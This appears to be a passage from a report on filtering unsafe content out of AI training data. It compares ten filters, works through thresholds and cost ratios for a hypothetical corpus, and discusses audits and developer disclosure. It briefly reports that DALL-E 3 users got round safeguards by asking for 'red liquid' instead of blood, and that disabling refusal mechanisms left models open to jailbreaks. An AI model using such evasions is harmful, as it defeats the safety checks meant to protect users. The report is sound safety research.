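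They think the remaining unsafe outputs arise mainly because the model combines things it has learned from safe images. OpenAI's testers found that users could exploit this ability in DALL-E 3 by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. The measured rate of unsafe outputs also depends on which classifier is used. For the model trained without flagged images, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, although all four flagged more outputs as unsafe when the training data contained more unsafe images.

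Changing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator, helped more than filtering. Friedrich and colleagues tried SafeCLIP, an encoder already trained to ignore unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, 1.2% unsafe data | Unsafe outputs, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (standard) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

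With SafeCLIP, even the model trained on unfiltered data did better than the standard model trained on filtered data. Filtering still helped with every encoder, by 3.4 to 4.1 points.

Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model, and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe data. The advantage of filtering shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model should measure the filter's benefit again afterwards.

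Filtering out the 1.2% did not reduce image quality. The filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same on realism, on how well images matched their prompts, and on a measure of human preference. These scores are averages over many subjects, and the study did not measure how often or how well the models depicted different groups of people. A filtered model could score well on all three and still have the problem OpenAI found, where requests for a chief executive produced images of almost all men.

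## Comparing the cases and working out a threshold

Ten attempts to keep unsafe material out of training data appear below. *Unknown* marks a figure that the published accounts leave out.

| Filter and target | Choice of threshold | Share removed | Audited precision | Known group effects | Measured effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: dual-use biology | To remove about 5% of annealing documents | 4.96% of annealing documents | *unknown* | *unknown* | Hazardous score of 30.5%, against 39.7% unfiltered |
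| Chen and colleagues: weapons | From test scores at several thresholds | *unknown* | Spot check only, no figure | *unknown* | Weapons score of 30.8%, against 33.7% unfiltered |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*: medicine, whole documents | Best F1 | 18% of documents | About half the tokens removed were medical | *unknown* | As good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 1/30 of the compute |
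| Minder and colleagues: harmful web text | Score of 3 or more out of 5 | 4.7% of documents | Under 1% for severe harm, 10% or more for moderate | *unknown* | No clear improvement in behaviour |
| C4 word list: offensive words | Any match | About 8% of documents | *unknown* | Removed 42% of African American English, 6.2% of White-aligned English | Untested by its auditors |
| DALL-E 2: violent and sexual images | Low, to favour recall | About 5% of images | Under 50% | "Woman" in captions down 14%, "man" down 6% | Less explicit images, but almost no female chief executives |
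| Stable Diffusion 2.0: adult images | 0.1, later raised to 0.98 | *unknown* | *unknown* | A similar classifier wrongly flagged far more women than men | Users struggled to generate people |
| Friedrich and colleagues: unsafe images | The classifier's own verdict | 1.2% of images | *unknown* | *unknown* | 16.6% unsafe outputs, against 20.6% unfiltered |
| Amazon: known child abuse images | "Over-inclusive", to avoid misses | 1,098,047 files, share *unknown* | 0.4% | *unknown* | *unknown* |
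| Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyberattack material | *unknown* | *unknown* | *unknown* | *unknown* | Hacking score of 81%, against 90.5% before |

Three of these filters each removed close to 5% of their material but had very different results, so the share removed is a poor guide to a filter's effects.

What the filter targets explains more of the difference between the cases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard, while filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity, or for narrow scientific topics, seems not to. Implementation matters too. The paper cites a study in which filtering did little for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

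Only the DALL-E 2 row of the table has something in every cell. The teams that measured dangerous knowledge didn't check whose writing they deleted, and most of the researchers who checked whose writing filters delete didn't train a model. Columns for recall on the real corpus and for the cost ratio each developer had in mind would be empty.

### A hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are harmful. The classifier's strict setting has 95% recall and a 4% false positive rate, and its lax setting has 70% recall and a 0.3% false positive rate. The developer could also use the strict setting and have a second reader check everything it flags.

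| | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 70,000 | 299,700 | 19% |
| Strict | 95,000 | 3,996,000 | 2.3% |
| Strict, then second reader | 85,500 | 199,800 | 30% |

Without the second reader, moving from lax to strict removes 25,000 more harmful documents and about 3.7 million more harmless ones, or 148 harmless documents for each harmful one. The strict setting is better only if keeping a harmful document is more than 148 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

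The strict setting removes only 42 harmless documents for each harmful one, so for a developer with a cost ratio of 100 it is better than no filter. The lax setting is better still, which the developer could easily miss by looking at the strict setting alone.

The figure of 148 also depends on the base rate. If only 0.05% of the corpus were harmful, it would be 296. If only one in five of the extra harmful documents would have changed the model, the figure would rise from 148 to about 740.

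The second reader in the example flags 90% of the harmful documents it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The two stages combined have a recall of 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, and a false positive rate of 4% × 5%, or 0.2%. Both error rates are lower than at the lax setting, so the two stages are better however a developer weighs the two errors, unless the extra reading costs too much. The strict setting without a second reader would still be best for a developer who thought a miss was more than about 400 times as bad as a false positive.

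The second reader has to judge about 4.1 million documents. At the prices Li, Zeller and colleagues calculated for Gemini 3 Flash, that would cost $6,000 to $27,000, compared with $140,000 to $660,000 for the whole corpus.

This result assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because a harmless virology paper that the classifier wrongly flags may well be wrongly flagged by the second reader too. The combination makes fewer errors of both kinds than the lax setting only if the second reader recognises at least 74% of the harmful documents it receives and wrongly flags no more than 7.5% of the harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the combination would remove 15,500 more harmful documents than the lax setting and about 500,000 more harmless ones, or about 32 extra harmless documents for each extra harmful one. Many developers would still accept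 that trade-off, but the combination would no longer be the better choice at every cost ratio.

### A group with more false positives

Now suppose one group wrote 5% of the documents, its base rate is also 0.1%, and the strict setting wrongly flags 12% of its harmless documents. The overall false positive rate is still 4%, so the rate for everyone else is about 3.6%. The group loses about 600,000 harmless documents, which is 15% of all wrongful removals. Its share of the corpus falls only from 5% to 4.6%, so a developer who checked only the make-up of the filtered corpus might not notice that the filter had removed 12% of the group's harmless documents.

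The cost rule can favour a different threshold for this group even if the developer isn't separately aiming for fairness. Suppose the lax setting also wrongly flags the group's documents three times as often as the average, at 0.9%. Moving from lax to strict then removes about 444 harmless documents for each extra harmful one within the group, and 132 among everyone else. A developer with a cost ratio of 200 should use the lax setting for the group and the strict one for the rest, if they can tell which documents come from the group. If they can't, a second reader trained on the group's language may help more.

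### Estimating the base rate and auditing below the threshold

A real developer has to measure these quantities, and must first define the harm. In the harmful web text that Minder and colleagues scored, the estimated base rate is about 0.04% if the target is severe harm and at least ten times higher if it includes moderate harm. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided the difficulty of defining acceptable behaviour by using an existing test as their target. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a developer setting a threshold for a product needs to specify what the model should be unable or unwilling to do.

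The base rate should come from a random sample of the whole corpus, and the sample must be large if harmful material is rare. A sample of 10,000 documents from the hypothetical corpus would contain about 10 harmful ones. Chance alone makes that count so uncertain that the break-even cost ratio could be anywhere from about 80 to 310. A sample of 100,000 would narrow the range to about 120 to 180.

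A language model can label a sample that large, but people have to check what it flags. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 100, it would flag about 1,100 documents in a sample that had only 100 harmful ones.

A developer choosing between two thresholds can learn more by sampling only the documents that score between them. In the example, that band holds about 3.7 million documents, and one in 149 is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 from the band would contain about 67 harmful documents, enough to estimate that the break-even ratio is between about 120 and 190. This estimate is nearly as precise as the one from the sample of 100,000 from the whole corpus, and it requires reading only a tenth as many documents.

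The band gives no information about harmful documents that score below both thresholds. At the strict setting, 5,000 harmful documents stay in the corpus, among nearly 96 million others. A random sample of 100,000 kept documents would contain only about five harmful ones. The developer should take this sample anyway, because a much larger number would show that recall is lower than it was on the test set.

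A targeted search for harmful documents in unusual wording or other languages can reveal a kind of document that the filter always misses. It can't give a rate, because its results aren't a random sample.

In a two-stage filter, the audit must also cover the documents that the first stage cleared. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist cleared more than 90% of the documents, so the classifier never scored them. An audit that sampled only from just below the classifier's threshold would miss all of them.

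Errors by group are easier to measure. If only one in 1,000 of a group's documents is harmful, the group's removal rate is almost the same as its false positive rate. Running the filter on a few thousand of the group's documents is then enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 12% from one of 4%, and differences in base rates can't explain much of such a gap between groups.

Doing the same for subjects is also worthwhile. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a standard set of quality rules on the technical web pages that the company had chosen to keep. The rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject area (science and engineering, code, and mathematics). Reflection AI therefore sorted pages by subject first and used different filters for each. A safety filter could likewise delete much of the virology or chemistry text that a developer wants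 to keep, and an average over the whole corpus would not show the loss.

### Testing thresholds on small models

Audits count documents, but the developer also needs to know how each threshold changes the model. Measuring this requires training several small models, whose results can overstate or understate the effect on a larger one.

Tests on small models can make false positives look less harmful than they are. A small model needs less text, so it has plenty of unused documents to replace the ones a filter deletes, while the full-sized model may have to repeat what is left. Beam's final run went through its text 1.73 times on average. Reflection AI therefore reduced the text available to its small test models in proportion, so that they repeated each source about as often as the final model would. Chen and colleagues drew each filtered corpus from a larger pool, so their comparison leaves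 out any harm from having less text.

A benefit may also fail to show up in small models. Minder and colleagues compared models trained with annotations from the start with models trained on untreated text. On moral dilemmas, the advantage was about 2 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points for models with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. A team that ran only the smaller experiment would probably have given up on the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, even a model with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests when it trained on ordinary web pages, which leaves little room to measure how much knowledge a filter removes.

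Reflection AI tests each change to its data on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). It found little useful signal below 500 million and treats changes of less than 5% in training efficiency as noise. These tests measured general ability, so a test of dangerous knowledge may need larger models.

Such tests are affordable for a well-funded laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each full run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the computing contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Skipping the tests may cost more because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

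The developer should repeat the audit whenever the data change. At one setting, the share of documents the biology filter removed was more than twice as high in the annealing data as in the pretraining data. A new model may also need a new threshold even if the data stay the same. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

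### Alternatives to deletion

A document near the threshold is a doubtful case, and deleting it is only one way to handle it. Similarly, doctors who use active surveillance monitor some small tumours instead of operating on them.

| Treatment | What the model can still learn from the flagged text | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing | The whole document |
| Replace flagged words with blanks | Whatever the surrounding words give away | The flagged words, and some of the sense of the rest |
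| Mask flagged words | Possibly something, because the words remain as context | Practice in predicting those words |
| Down-weight the document | The same content, more slowly | Part of the document's value |
| Tag or annotate it | Everything | A few extra tokens |
| Rewrite it | Any facts that survive the rewriting | The original wording, and the compute for rewriting |

Tagging and annotation leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Chen and colleagues object to tagging because a jailbreak might bring that knowledge out. An experiment by Minder and colleagues supports the objection. When they disabled the part of each model's internal activity that drives refusals, all the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the annotated ones lost the most resistance. The annotated models' answers to questions about values held up better, and models annotated from the start kept their lead on these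 questions. Annotation therefore seems better suited to shaping a model's tendencies than to withholding facts.

Down-weighting probably leaves most of the knowledge too. None of the ten filters down-weighted hazardous text, so the evidence is indirect. According to Marosi and Antal's chess formula, a model trained on a fifth of the relevant examples still chooses a legal move 95% of the time. If giving documents a fifth of their normal weight has the same effect as keeping a fifth of them, down-weighting by that much would achieve very little.

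Whether rewriting is suitable depends on the document. Putting a harmful subject in context, as Maini and colleagues did, suits a page of racial abuse. For a weapons document, the rewriter would have to remove the dangerous detail every time.

O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the detail with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the results to the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

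The realistic options for hazardous knowledge near the threshold are therefore a second reader, blanks or masking, though blanks and masking carry some risk of leakage. If the filter in the hypothetical example blanked out only a tenth of each document scoring between the two thresholds, and that tenth held all the harmful content, the break-even ratio would fall from 148 to about 15.

### What developers disclose

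Outsiders can rarely check any of this. For the August 2026 version of their survey, Casper and colleagues looked at ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025 and recorded how much information each family's documentation included about selecting training data for safety.

| Amount of documentation | Model families |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 |
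| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 |

Even six out of ten overstates what is known about filtering, because some of the paragraphs concern data for later safety training. The survey also covered six image and video generators, two of which had a brief mention of filtering. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may filter its data without saying so. They chose the models in October 2025, so the survey doesn't cover newer releases.

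The Beam report, from November 2026, suggests that habits have not changed much. Its account of safety filtering is one short paragraph, in which Reflection AI says it removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with sensitive personal information, but gives no threshold, removal rate or error rate. The company leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

The same report gives much more detail on other matters. It describes how the company cut 245 billion raw web pages to 97 billion by removing exact duplicates, and how much technical text the standard quality rules would have removed. It also gives both kinds of error for the finished model's refusals, but neither for the training-data filter. Beam declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, which correspond to a recall of 88.9% and a false positive rate of 18.5%.

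Developers rarely explain why they withhold such details. In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that private companies don't want to help competitors and fear copyright lawsuits over what they trained on. Both reasons are plausible, but they come from outsiders.

Security is another reason. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered documents "in an abundance of caution", even though they were filtering only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The biology papers they used to retrain their models came from a project that cost more than $200,000. An attacker with access to a public collection of everything a weapons filter removed could skip much of that work.

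None of these reasons is a strong argument for withholding the share of data removed, the precision in an audited sample or the false positive rate for each dialect. Those figures reveal little about sources or methods, and they wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A company might still fear bad publicity if the error rates were high.

Publishing the figures would not prove they are accurate. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had left certain data out of training without revealing the data it did use, but these methods still require far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.
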